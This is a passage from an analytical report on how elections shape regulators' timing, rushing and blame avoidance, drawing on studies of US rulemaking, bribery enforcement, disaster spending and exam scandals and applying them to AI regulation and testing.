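The effect was modest. Enforcement fell by at most about 13 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much it varies from month to month, and the estimates for individual months were imprecise. Berenberg-Gossler and Pina found no clear catch-up after the election.

Dolan (2025), in *Are sheriffs easing off traffic tickets to sway voters?*, described a study by Min Su and Christian Buerger of 57 California counties from 2003 to 2020. In years when sheriffs stood for election, counties collected 35 cents less per person in traffic fines, a fall of 9 per cent. The fall was about 15 per cent in competitive races. Revenue recovered the following year. Su and Buerger found no cycle in court fines or delinquent property taxes, which sheriffs do not control. Their figures cannot show whether sheriffs ordered fewer stops,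 let more drivers off or moved officers to other work.

### The White House and the 2012 election

These studies compare dates and seldom include testimony from the officials involved. The slowdown in US federal rulemaking before the 2012 presidential election is unusual because officials described the instructions they had received.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's budget office, reviews significant rules before federal agencies issue them. An executive order generally gives it 90 days. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure, examined these reviews in *Statement #18* (2013). It reported that they took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. According to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS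 Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules*, ACUS's consultant, Curtis Copeland, found that only two agencies waited more than 90 days on average in 2011, compared with seven in 2012 and 17 in early 2013.

Copeland's report drew on interviews with 14 people at 11 departments and agencies. Several senior employees said reviews took longer because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the election. By their account, quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013), agencies were told not to issue such rules unless they were absolutely necessary, for example because of a court deadline, or the agency could show that they were uncontroversial.

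The Washington Post reached a similar conclusion from documents and its own interviews. *White House delayed rules before election*, the version in The Japan Times (2013), reports that some officials had orders to hold back proposals for up to a year. The delays affected parts of the president's health insurance law, pollution controls for industrial boilers and limits on workers' exposure to silica dust. A rule requiring cleaner petrol was ready in December 2011 but did not come out until March 2013, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*. A former official said that only two managers at the Environmental Protection Agency could request a major rule in 2012. Common Dreams (2013) quoted the same official as recalling that, as the election approached, word went out that the White House was not keen to review new rules.

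Some of the delays were reported as they happened. In July 2012, more than three months before the vote, AP's *As the election nears new rules face delays* (2012) described a growing list of late rules. One rule would limit water pollution in Florida, a state likely to be critical in the election. The government had moved the rule's start date from March 2012 to January 2013.

A spokeswoman for the budget office said the office worked as quickly as possible but took the time needed to get complex rules right. The administration had repeatedly called any delay until after the election coincidental, but seven current and former officials said the motives behind many of the delays were clearly political, according to a passage from the Post that the Cato Institute quoted.

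The averages don't show accurately when reviews slowed, because OIRA records the length of a review only when it ends. One rule, on checking the safety of imported food, was under review from November 2011 to July 2013. It added nothing to the 2012 average, then counted as roughly 600 days when the review ended. The 140-day average therefore partly reflects officials clearing old rules after the election, and the 79-day average understates how slow reviews were in 2012. Neither includes the time that agencies spent holding proposals back or discussing them informally with OIRA before submitting them. The number of reviews also fell, from more than 700 to 424 in 2012, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama administration delayed Obamacare, environmental regulations to help Obama’s re-election*.

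Agency employees and former OIRA officials also gave other reasons for the delays, including a smaller staff at OIRA, longer consultations with other agencies and a reluctance to send weak rules back formally. These could have slowed reviews in any year, and they may also explain why the delays continued after the November 2012 election. In March 2014, 16 months after the election, 14 rules had been under review for more than two years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). The election could explain why a rule waited until the winter of 2012, but hardly why it was still waiting in March 2014.

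The testimony makes it very likely that the election caused some of the delay. How much of the delay it caused is unknown, because the case involves one administration and one election, with no similar government to compare it with.

### Pandemic restrictions

In the Covid-19 pandemic, delaying a decision could lead to deaths within weeks. Pulejo and Querubín (2021) asked whether leaders facing an election imposed weaker restrictions. They looked at how many days remained until the next election and whether the constitution allowed the leader to run again, neither of which leaders could easily change when the outbreak began. They wrote in EGAP's *COVID-19 Governance Series* that restrictions were less strict when an election was closer, but only where the leader could seek another term. This is good evidence of an electoral motive, since a purely administrative problem would also have affected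 leaders who could not run again.

Later research suggests the pattern was not universal. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022), using a different approach, found that governments closer to an election imposed stricter rules. Grechyna (2023), in *Elections and Policies*, tried to reconcile the two results with weekly data from 178 countries, 54 of which held elections in the first year of the pandemic. Governments gradually relaxed restrictions as a vote approached, but the trend came from countries that were poorer, less democratic, or had less trust between people. Economic support did not change significantly.

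Grechyna notes that easing restrictions may have been sensible in poorer countries. Their populations are younger, and the strict lockdowns that rich countries adopted early on may not have suited them. So the association with elections does not prove that leaders put votes ahead of health.

*The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* reports that the Georgian government hesitated to bring back broad restrictions in autumn 2020, when the country held a parliamentary election on 31 October. The prime minister publicly defended free elections as the priority, while some officials admitted that the campaign period had harmed efforts to contain the virus. An independent study attributed at least 1,250 excess deaths to the elections as a whole, but did not separate out the effect of the government's hesitation.

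### Which AI decisions are open to delay

Officials tend to put off actions whose burdens voters would notice before the election and whose benefits they might never see. For example, a driver remembers a speeding ticket, but nobody knows which accident it prevented. Officials must also be free to wait. Commissioners requested fewer special examinations while routine ones continued, and in 2012 a court deadline could get a rule past the White House.

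When harm is already visible, an approaching election can push regulators to act instead of delaying, because doing nothing becomes the greater political risk. *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics* examined state insurance regulation after storms and other natural disasters. Elected regulators close to an election were more likely to act in consumers' interests, even at a cost to insurers.

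Several, but not all, decisions about AI have the features that favour delay. The last column of the table below gives predictions based on the older research.

| AI decision | What voters would notice | Freedom to wait | Likely effect of a coming vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a flawed system in public services | Queues and lost services | High, unless the law sets a threshold | Delay |
| Tightening safety rules during an investment boom | Costs to companies and later product launches | High | Delay, perhaps without a later catch-up |
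| Opening an investigation before any harm is public | News that oversight may have failed | High | Delay |
| Running a test on a date fixed by law | Very little | Low | Little change |
| Responding to an AI incident already in the news | The harm itself | High in law, but waiting is politically costly | Faster action, possibly a rush |

Officials who regulate AI may find it easier to delay than insurance commissioners do. Insurance regulators can compare the capital in an insurer's filed accounts with a set standard. For many AI risks, experts have not agreed on what test result should trigger action. An official who wants to wait can ask for another evaluation, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the request was made out of caution.

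The 2012 case suggests that a president can influence federal agencies, so federal officials may also face electoral pressure. The federal regulators of investment advisers did not respond to elections for governor, but governors have no direct control over them. The Commerce Department's testing centre is not officially tasked with blocking a model's release, so any delay there would more likely involve postponing a test or holding back its results.

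The harm from waiting also depends on what happens in the meantime. A regulator that acts late can still close a failing insurer, although doing so will cost more. If a developer makes a dangerous model available for download while an official waits for the election to pass, a later order cannot recover the copies people have already made.

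## Rush: visible action before a vote, and neglect of prevention

Officials tend to delay action that would burden their own voters, but they may act sooner than they otherwise would if the burden falls on people who cannot vote in the coming election.

### Foreign firms and American senators

American bribery cases are the clearest example of this. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 lets US authorities penalise companies that bribe officials abroad, including foreign companies that operate in the United States. On average, eight years pass between the bribe and the penalty, so prosecutors have a stock of old cases and considerable freedom over when to announce one. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2021) compared 589 cases with Senate election dates between 1985 and 2017. It assigned American companies to their home states and foreign companies to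 the states where they had the most subsidiaries. Only about a third of Senate seats come up every two years, so states without a race served as a comparison.

In the year before a Senate election, the chance of enforcement against a foreign company in that state rose by 23 per cent, but it did not rise for American companies that also did business abroad. The absolute change was small, about 0.14 percentage points on a yearly chance of roughly 0.6 per cent. In the raw figures, cases against foreign companies rose from 49 to 101 in the last three months before the vote. Cases might bunch in the autumn anyway because the US government's financial year ends on 30 September, but that should affect American companies too.

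Only the public part of the process followed the electoral calendar. The authorities open investigations in secret, and they did not open more of them before elections. The pre-election rise in public actions came mainly from the Justice Department, which the Senate Judiciary Committee oversees, and it was weaker for foreign companies in industries important to the state's economy. An additional case against a foreign company was associated with about 2.2 per cent more votes for the incumbent senator's party.

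Cohen and Li also found signs that prosecutors had rushed. Cases brought against foreign companies before elections were less likely to reach court and more likely to end in a plea agreement. They also covered fewer forms of bribery and brought lower penalties per dollar of bribes. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on timing, because a company may also plead guilty when the case against it is strong.

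The study has no record of a senator asking for a prosecution, and its main example fits its argument poorly. The Justice Department charged Total, a French oil company with its US base in Texas, in May 2013, about 17 months before the Texas senator John Cornyn faced re-election in November 2014.

### Labour inspections in Chile

A crackdown can also please one group of voters at the expense of another, so whether a government orders one depends much on which group it needs. Gainza, Espejo and Livert (2025), in *The Right and the Politics of Labor Informality Enforcement*, studied planned labour inspections in Chile's 345 municipalities from 2005 to 2019. Among other things, inspectors look for people working without legal protection. Small businesses that follow the rules often want more inspections because they compete with businesses that don't, and the Chilean right seeks the support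 of their owners.

Under right-wing governments, inspections increased in presidential election years. They were also more frequent where the previous presidential race had been close, and a margin one percentage point narrower was associated with 0.33 more inspections per 1,000 firms. Neither pattern was significant under left-wing governments. This difference may not be ideological. Gainza and colleagues cite Brazilian research in which mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party slowed inspections, apparently to win over informal workers.

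The result on timing rests on very little evidence, because Chile held four presidential elections in this period and the right was in office for only one of them, in 2013. The whole country voted on the same day, so anything else that increased inspections that year would look like an electoral effect. Right-wing governments also gave the inspectorate more money and staff, and in one test the higher rate lasted for two years after the election year. The result on close races is less exposed to this problem, because margins changed by different amounts in different places.

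### Bursts of lawmaking

Parliaments also speed up before elections. *The Political Legislation Cycle* (Lagona and Padovano, 2008) examined the laws that the Italian parliament passed between 1948 and 2001. Parliament passed more laws at the end of each legislative term, particularly when the governing coalition was fragmented. In their model, this late burst helps hold the coalition together.

Sy (2025), in *Political legislation cycles*, found a similar pattern in a panel of twenty countries. Lawmaking fell early in the term and surged before the election, most of all in the last six months. The cycles were much larger in countries with proportional representation.

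Deadlines could produce the same burst even if legislators weren't thinking about voters. In many parliaments, unfinished bills die when the term ends, so members hurry to pass them. Massachusetts has had a rule since 1995 that discourages major lawmaking in the weeks around an election. As a result, its legislature does most of its work before 31 July in election years, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Mariano Major Deals Possible Before or After Election*. But a deadline should affect all bills alike, and Sy found that across eight countries, laws providing public goods peaked before elections, while laws serving private interests had a weaker cycle. This difference fits a government trying to please voters at large.

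Laws passed in a rush before an election are not necessarily worse. Michigan Public (2022) lists several major American laws from election years, including the tax overhaul that Ronald Reagan signed in October 1986. An election may force politicians to finish work that is nearly ready.

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) describes conditions in which the quality of legislation suffers. When the bureaucracy is inefficient, people find it hard to tell what a new law has achieved, so incompetent politicians can pass laws to look like skilled reformers. Political instability strengthens this incentive, and Italy produced significantly more poor-quality legislation after the political upheavals of the early 1990s. AI law may be vulnerable to the same problem, since few voters can judge whether a technical rule works.

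### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists feared was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, the day after losing the North Carolina primary to Ronald Reagan, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population. Congress provided $135 million in April and accepted liability for vaccine injuries in August, after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Vaccination began on 1 October, a month before the presidential election, and Ford was vaccinated on camera two weeks later.

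More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December, after Ford had lost the election, the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that the vaccine caused in roughly one recipient in 100,000.

Ford's best defence is that he followed his experts. The head of the government's disease control centre had recommended mass vaccination, and the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin backed it. Manufacturers grew the virus in eggs, which took months, so they had to start in the spring to be ready for winter. The US government also began vaccinating in October against a new swine flu in 2009, a year without a national election. The timetable is therefore weak evidence about Ford's motives.

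The decision to vaccinate everyone is harder to defend than the decision to make the vaccine, because the government could have stored the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the next administration, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at that stage. Overconfident experts could have made the same mistake in a year without an election.

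### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In April 2002, the House of Representatives voted 334 to 90 for a fairly mild bill on company accounts. On 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses. One month later, the House voted 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0 for a much stricter bill, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, 14 weeks before the midterm elections.

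Critics argue that Congress paid too little attention to costs, especially that of having auditors check each company's internal financial controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from that requirement.

But Congress had been working on the law for months. The Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings early in the year and approved its bill on 18 June, a week before WorldCom's disclosure. Legislators also left much of the detail to regulators, who could take longer over it. The scandal made the prepared bill very hard to oppose, and the approaching election probably made opposing it look even riskier. We can't tell from this one case how much each contributed, because the scandal broke in the run-up to the election.

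### The Covid-19 vaccine, 2020

In the summer of 2020, President Donald Trump said a Covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said she would not take his word alone on the vaccine's safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing stricter guidance on emergency authorisation. In September, Trump said the White House might not approve the guidance.

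The FDA published the guidance on 6 October. It asked manufacturers to observe at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the final dose. This made authorisation before the election practically impossible, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Pfizer, which was furthest ahead, announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked. The company applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data, and received it on 11 December.

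There was a serious case for authorising the vaccine sooner, since Covid-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week and the vaccine turned out to be about 95 per cent effective. The government's vaccine programme had gained much of its speed by paying for doses before the trial results were known, which did not weaken the trials. Some of Trump's supporters suspected instead that officials or the company had held back good news until after the vote.

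The FDA argued that most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks of a dose, and that many people would refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had hurried. Its guidance was not legally binding, but it set a numerical standard that anyone could check, and the FDA published it before the trial results were known. Nine manufacturers had also promised in September to seek authorisation only after meeting the agency's standards. Overriding the guidance would have been visible to the public, and the companies would not have cooperated.

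### Why prevention wins few votes

In all three cases, the public already knew about the danger. Governments find it harder to win credit for protecting people from disasters that haven't happened yet.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with support for the president's party at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous votes.

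Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes, but preparedness spending, on things like flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points there for the president's party. In a separate calculation, based on a 1 per cent rise in relief spending nationwide, they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

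Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent annual depreciation. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the long-run figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The next project might also return less than the average one, if governments had already built the best. Even a return of $3 per dollar would justify spending more.

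Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no more credit than others, so confusion over which president was responsible doesn't seem to explain it. Large projects earned no more credit than small ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for example as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not when it paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared goods.

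Voters also responded about as strongly to relief over the whole three years as to relief in the final year. Neglect of prevention should therefore be steady rather than follow a strict electoral cycle, because a government has little to gain from prevention at any point in its term. Comparing the months before and after a vote will not reveal this neglect.

### Voters who distrust prevention spending

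Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that governments could underspend on prevention even if voters were fully rational. In its model, only politicians know their own motives. Voters are certain that the government spends less on prevention than is good for them, but they still re-elect it at very high rates.

Voters are suspicious of large prevention budgets because they cannot easily check whether the money has bought real protection. That also makes the money attractive to a politician who wants to steal it or reward friends. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one government in five is corrupt. Corrupt governments always ask for a large prevention budget, while honest ones ask only when the danger justifies it, which is half the time. Of every 100 governments, 20 corrupt and 40 honest ones would ask for a large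 budget. A voter who sees such a request will put the chance of corruption at 20 in 60, or 33 per cent. An untested challenger has only a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, so the voter prefers the challenger.

An honest government that expects this will keep the budget small even when the danger is real, and a corrupt one that wants another term may do the same. Voters then have no reason to replace either, although they know that somebody should be spending more.

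If this explanation is right, independent audits should make prevention more popular, because voters could then tell useful spending from waste. If voters are merely short-sighted, audits should make little difference.

### Evidence that voters do want prevention

More recent research suggests that voters may not be indifferent to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption a particularly good reason to prefer relief, which counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

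Gilens and colleagues also described a state governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The governor's gain in support over one who had not increased spending was 3.3 times larger if the money went to prevention than if it went to relief.

Supporting something in a survey commits people to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82 per cent of the disaster preparedness measures that state legislatures referred to them at general elections, compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred this way. But only 11 measures were about preparedness, and one more defeat would have put their approval rate below the average. Some also followed a recent disaster. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1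 billion for flood control.

Public interest in prevention can fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain a fall of that size.

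The two sets of results can both be right if voters want prevention but rarely learn who has provided it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had spent, but a real voter may never hear about a new drainage channel and won't see the flood it prevented. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that also supports this explanation. The study traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the advantages of preparedness, rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters.

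Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has no reason to advertise a prevention project, and so never learns whether it would have won votes.

Some evidence suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave preparedness grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because the counties may have differed in other ways. Their finding that large projects earned no more credit than small ones also fits poorly with the idea, since large projects should be easier to notice. A better test would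 compare similar places with and without local news coverage of a preparedness project, but Healy and Malhotra had no data on coverage.

### Which AI measures fit

A ban on fake sexual images made with AI is suited to quick action because the victims are identifiable, almost nobody defends the practice, and the burden falls on offenders and online platforms. But a measure this popular may pass even when no election is near. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which covers such images, by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, almost 18 months before the midterms. A similar ban passed just before an election would count as rushed only if legislators had skipped checks they would normally make.

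California's decisions in September 2024 fit this pattern more closely. Seven weeks before the presidential election, the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law, effective immediately, against deceptive AI-made election material. A federal judge blocked most of it two weeks later on free speech grounds. Also in September, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm.

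One visible measure went ahead and one preventive measure failed, as the theory predicts, but there are other explanations. Newsom was not on the ballot, and state law required him to decide on both bills by the end of September. There was an obvious reason for the election law to take effect before the election. Newsom also said he vetoed the preventive bill because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

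The bribery study suggests that before a vote, governments might also rush to penalize or ban a foreign AI company that employs few local people. Such a company may pose a real security risk, so the timing alone would be weak evidence of an electoral motive. Researchers could check whether the government also opened more confidential investigations before the vote. If only public announcements increased, an electoral motive would be more likely. Researchers might have to wait years to check this, because the investigations are secret.

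Funding for model testing is much more like flood defence. If testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer repairs it, the public sees nothing happen. Governments can publicise a new levee, but they have to keep some test results secret. The classified testing that the US government set up in June 2026 makes it even harder for officials to claim credit. Voters also cannot easily tell a good laboratory from a wasteful one, or from one that is too friendly to the companies it tests. Funding will therefore probably be low throughout the term, with no particular dip before an election.

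Payments to people who lose money to AI fraud would be the equivalent of disaster relief. They go directly to individuals, who know where the money came from. A government that cared only about votes would probably prefer such payments to the testing that might have prevented the fraud, unless it could also make the testing visible to voters.

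## How politicians avoid blame, and whether it works

Officials in a government that neglects prevention know they may eventually have to explain a disaster. Research on blame avoidance covers both how they prepare for that possibility and what they do when a disaster happens.

### Why avoiding blame often beats claiming credit

Suppose an AI system for checking tax returns would save 10 million people £10 each but wrongly charge 50,000 people £1,000 each. The total gain is £100 million and the total loss is £50 million. If voters weigh losses three times as heavily as gains, the loss counts as £150 million, so the minister has a political reason to reject a system whose benefits exceed its costs. This example probably understates the problem, because the 50,000 would know what had happened to them, while few of the 10 million would notice an extra £10.

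Weaver argued that politicians in this position try to keep the issue off the agenda, find a scapegoat, leave the decision to someone else or join whichever side is popular. They may even give up powers that could have won them credit. In 1972, for example, the US Congress tied Social Security pensions to inflation. Members lost the chance to vote for a popular increase before each election, but they no longer risked blame for one that was too small. Avoiding blame was not the only motive, since some members mainly wanted to hold spending down.

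A technology can also bring politicians credit at first and blame later. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, traced this shift in US asbestos policy between the 1920s and the 1980s. A minister who claims credit for launching an AI tool could likewise face blame if its harms appear years later.

### Presentation, agency and policy

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts ways of avoiding blame into three types: presentation, agency and policy. Presentation means influencing what people think about the harm or its cause. If an AI system wrongly stops people's benefits, the minister might say that human staff used to make more mistakes, or that local councils supplied bad data.

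Agency methods place responsibility with someone else. A minister might hire a contractor to run the benefits system and let an independent regulator decide whether to suspend it. Voluntary testing agreements can have a similar effect, whatever their purpose, because the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Officials who use policy methods choose rules that leave little to blame them for. A department could adopt a written rule that it must suspend any AI system whose error rate passes 2 per cent. No official would then have to defend a personal decision to suspend a system or keep it running. Such a rule may also be good policy, since it stops officials from delaying a suspension until after an election.

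All three families appeared in Britain after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams in 2020. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise teachers' proposed grades. It lowered almost 40 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places, and the government abandoned it within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top civil servant was to leave, but the education secretary stayed (Bush 2020, *Is the government dodging the blame for the exam results fiasco?*). Bush argued that officials were only partly scapegoats for a political failure, because Ofqual was an independent body.

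In 2021, governments across the UK relied on teachers' assessments without an algorithm. According to *COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK* (2022), the results were about as unequal as in 2020, but no comparable political crisis followed. Ministers had removed the algorithm, which was the part of the process that people blamed.

### Before and after a failure

Agency and policy methods need to be in place before something goes wrong. A minister who makes a regulator responsible for an AI system the week after it fails is unlikely to convince anyone that the regulator is to blame. After a failure, officials rely mostly on presentation, although they can also dismiss a subordinate, appoint an inquiry or promise reforms.

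A minister who hands AI testing to an independent body to avoid later blame also can't claim much credit if the testing goes well. This suggests that ministers will delegate most where failures are likely and politically damaging. Once a failure is public, a minister has little credit left to lose and will use whatever defence is available.

Researchers can observe a minister's public response to a scandal, but preparation to avoid blame is harder to study because, if it succeeds, there may be no scandal. Motives are also hard to identify. Ministers may create an independent AI regulator because they fear blame or because their own department lacks expertise. Comparing fields with different risks of blame can help separate these motives. If a government delegated decisions about AI in policing but kept equally technical decisions about AI in weather forecasting, fear of blame would be a more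 likely motive.

### The staged retreat

People blame an official for a harm when they believe it was avoidable and the official was responsible. Denying the harm is the best defence if it works, because the question of responsibility then never arises. Hood and colleagues therefore expected officials to deny the problem first, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when they could defend no other position. They call this a staged retreat and divide each stage into three variants. The statements below are invented.

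| Stage | Variant | What a minister might say about a failed AI benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the problem | Flat denial | The system is working normally. |
| | Qualified denial | Every new system makes a few mistakes. |
| | Counter-attack | The opposition is frightening claimants. |
| Admit it, deny responsibility | Open question | An inquiry will find out who was at fault. |
| | Others responsible | The supplier gave us a faulty model. |
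| | Limited responsibility | We should have checked more often, but the fault was the supplier's. |
| Accept responsibility | Explanation | We switched it on before the tests were finished. |
| | Remedy | The department apologises and will repay everyone. |
| | Personal fault | I ignored a warning, and I am resigning. |

Hood and colleagues first tested the idea on two earlier exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grade boundaries led to a regrading that gave 1,945 candidates a better overall result. Hood and colleagues scored each story in about 100 days of coverage in six newspapers for how much blame it contained, and classified every official response.

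After the press storm began, ministers took 14 days in Scotland and 18 days in England to make a fairly full admission. But they did not retreat in an orderly way. In Scotland, the minister announced a review the day before the results were due. In England, ministers went back to denying the problem late in the affair, when it turned out to affect fewer pupils than feared. The exam authorities fitted the pattern of an orderly retreat even less well. The head of the Scottish authority resigned on the third day, while the English regulator never accepted responsibility.

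*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, a later study by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, covered 106 responses by four heads of government to scandals about their own conduct: Bill Clinton, Tony Blair, Bertie Ahern of Ireland and Jean Chrétien of Canada. It measured how long each leader waited before giving each kind of response, restarting the count after every response. Within 31 days, leaders had denied the problem in about 75 per cent of these waiting periods, denied responsibility in about 60 per cent and accepted responsibility in half. After about 40 days, responses no longer followed this order. Leaders who had already admitted the problem but denied responsibility accepted responsibility much sooner, with a wait an estimated 85 per cent shorter. That estimate is very imprecise because the model included only 16 acceptances.

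The four leaders also differed greatly, which the pooled results don't show. Ahern made more than half of the 63 denials, Chrétien made 20 of the 21 denials of responsibility, and Clinton made 15 of the 22 acceptances. Ahern and Blair skipped the middle stage. The apparent sequence may therefore partly reflect differences between the leaders rather than stages that each of them went through. A leader in a personal scandal also has few other people to blame. An AI accident could involve a developer, a contractor and several agencies, so the middle stage might last much longer.

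### Which responses reduce blame

In the Scottish exam case, nothing ministers did measurably changed the next day's blame. In England, five of 12 interventions reduced blame, and four of those five involved an apology or a remedy. Two quick rebuttals increased blame, and the education secretary's resignation had no measurable effect.

In their study of heads of government, Hood and colleagues scored each newspaper article from 0 to 5 for blame and added up each day's scores. Their estimates imply that a total of 30 would fall to about 17 the next day and 10 the day after if the leader said nothing, but to about 11 and then 3 if the leader personally accepted responsibility. When they included statements by spokespeople, accepting responsibility had no significant effect. Leaders may also have apologised when they expected the story to fade, which would make apologies look more effective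 than they were.

Survey experiments are less open to that objection, because the researchers decide which response people see. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that people thought more highly of an executive's leadership when the executive accepted responsibility for a crisis than when the executive deflected it, for both invented and real crises.

Officials usually deny a problem first, even though accepting responsibility seems to work well. One explanation is that a successful denial leaves no scandal for researchers to study, so failed denials are overrepresented in their research. Admitting a problem can also get a minister fired or help someone sue the government, and newspaper coverage doesn't measure those risks.

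If an AI system failed ten days before an election and ministers retreated as slowly as in the exam cases, people would vote before anyone accepted responsibility. The opposition would have a strong reason to press ministers to accept it sooner, because a recent failure is a good argument for a change of government. Neither study of staged retreat tested whether an upcoming election changes its pace.

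### Contests over the meaning of a crisis

After a crisis, officials and their critics compete over how the public should understand what happened. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) call this a "framing contest" in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on political crises. In 2009 they developed the idea into a theory with three frames, drawing on 15 cases. If an AI agent disabled a hospital network, for example, one minister might call it an ordinary computer fault, another might call it a serious attack by foreign hackers and defend existing policy, and critics might call it proof that the government should have licensed such agents.

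The contest over blame can damage leaders, leave them unharmed or strengthen them. According to the theory, recently elected leaders should survive more easily because people associate them less with the policies that failed. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from about 51 to 90 per cent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, less than eight months into his presidency. It fell to about 40 per cent after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, his fifth year in office. Time in office could explain the difference, but so could the cause of the harm. Foreign attackers were plainly to blame in 2001, whereas in 2005 the government's own relief effort was visibly failing.

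On 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence pointed to Islamist militants. The governing party had led in the polls, but it lost. The first accusation may have been sincere, since ETA had tried to bomb a train a few months earlier. But ministers also had a political reason to blame ETA, because an Islamist attack would remind voters of the government's unpopular support for the Iraq war. The war could also explain the defeat, so the case does not show how many votes the government lost by blaming the wrong group.

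A more systematic comparison, Pille and Prins's *The framing contest unravelled*, looked at Dutch mayors after riots in Hoek van Holland in 2009, Haren in 2012 and The Hague in 2014. It found no pattern linking the mayors' framing strategies to their political fortunes. Official inquiries, time in office and media pressure seemed to explain more, though three cases are too few to separate the effects of those factors.

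### Whether delegation protects politicians

Experiments on delegation measure how much people blame politicians for the same failure depending on who manages the service. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) asked 1,000 people online about badly maintained streets in England. They randomly assigned each person to be told that local politicians, a unit inside the council or a private firm managed the work, or to be told nothing about who managed it.

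James and colleagues reported that people blamed politicians more when told that politicians managed a service than when told nothing. People blamed politicians less when a unit inside the council was in charge than when politicians were. A contract with a private firm made no significant difference. Keeping their distance from a service may therefore mainly spare politicians the extra blame for managing it.

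With about 250 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of contracting smaller than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* had 3,600 participants and extended the experiment to Hong Kong and South Korea. It found support for the idea that contracting out protects politicians from blame. Marvel and Girth (2016), in *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, tested whether people blame politicians less when a contractor provides the service, or when more organisations stand between the politicians and the provider, and found mixed support for their theory.

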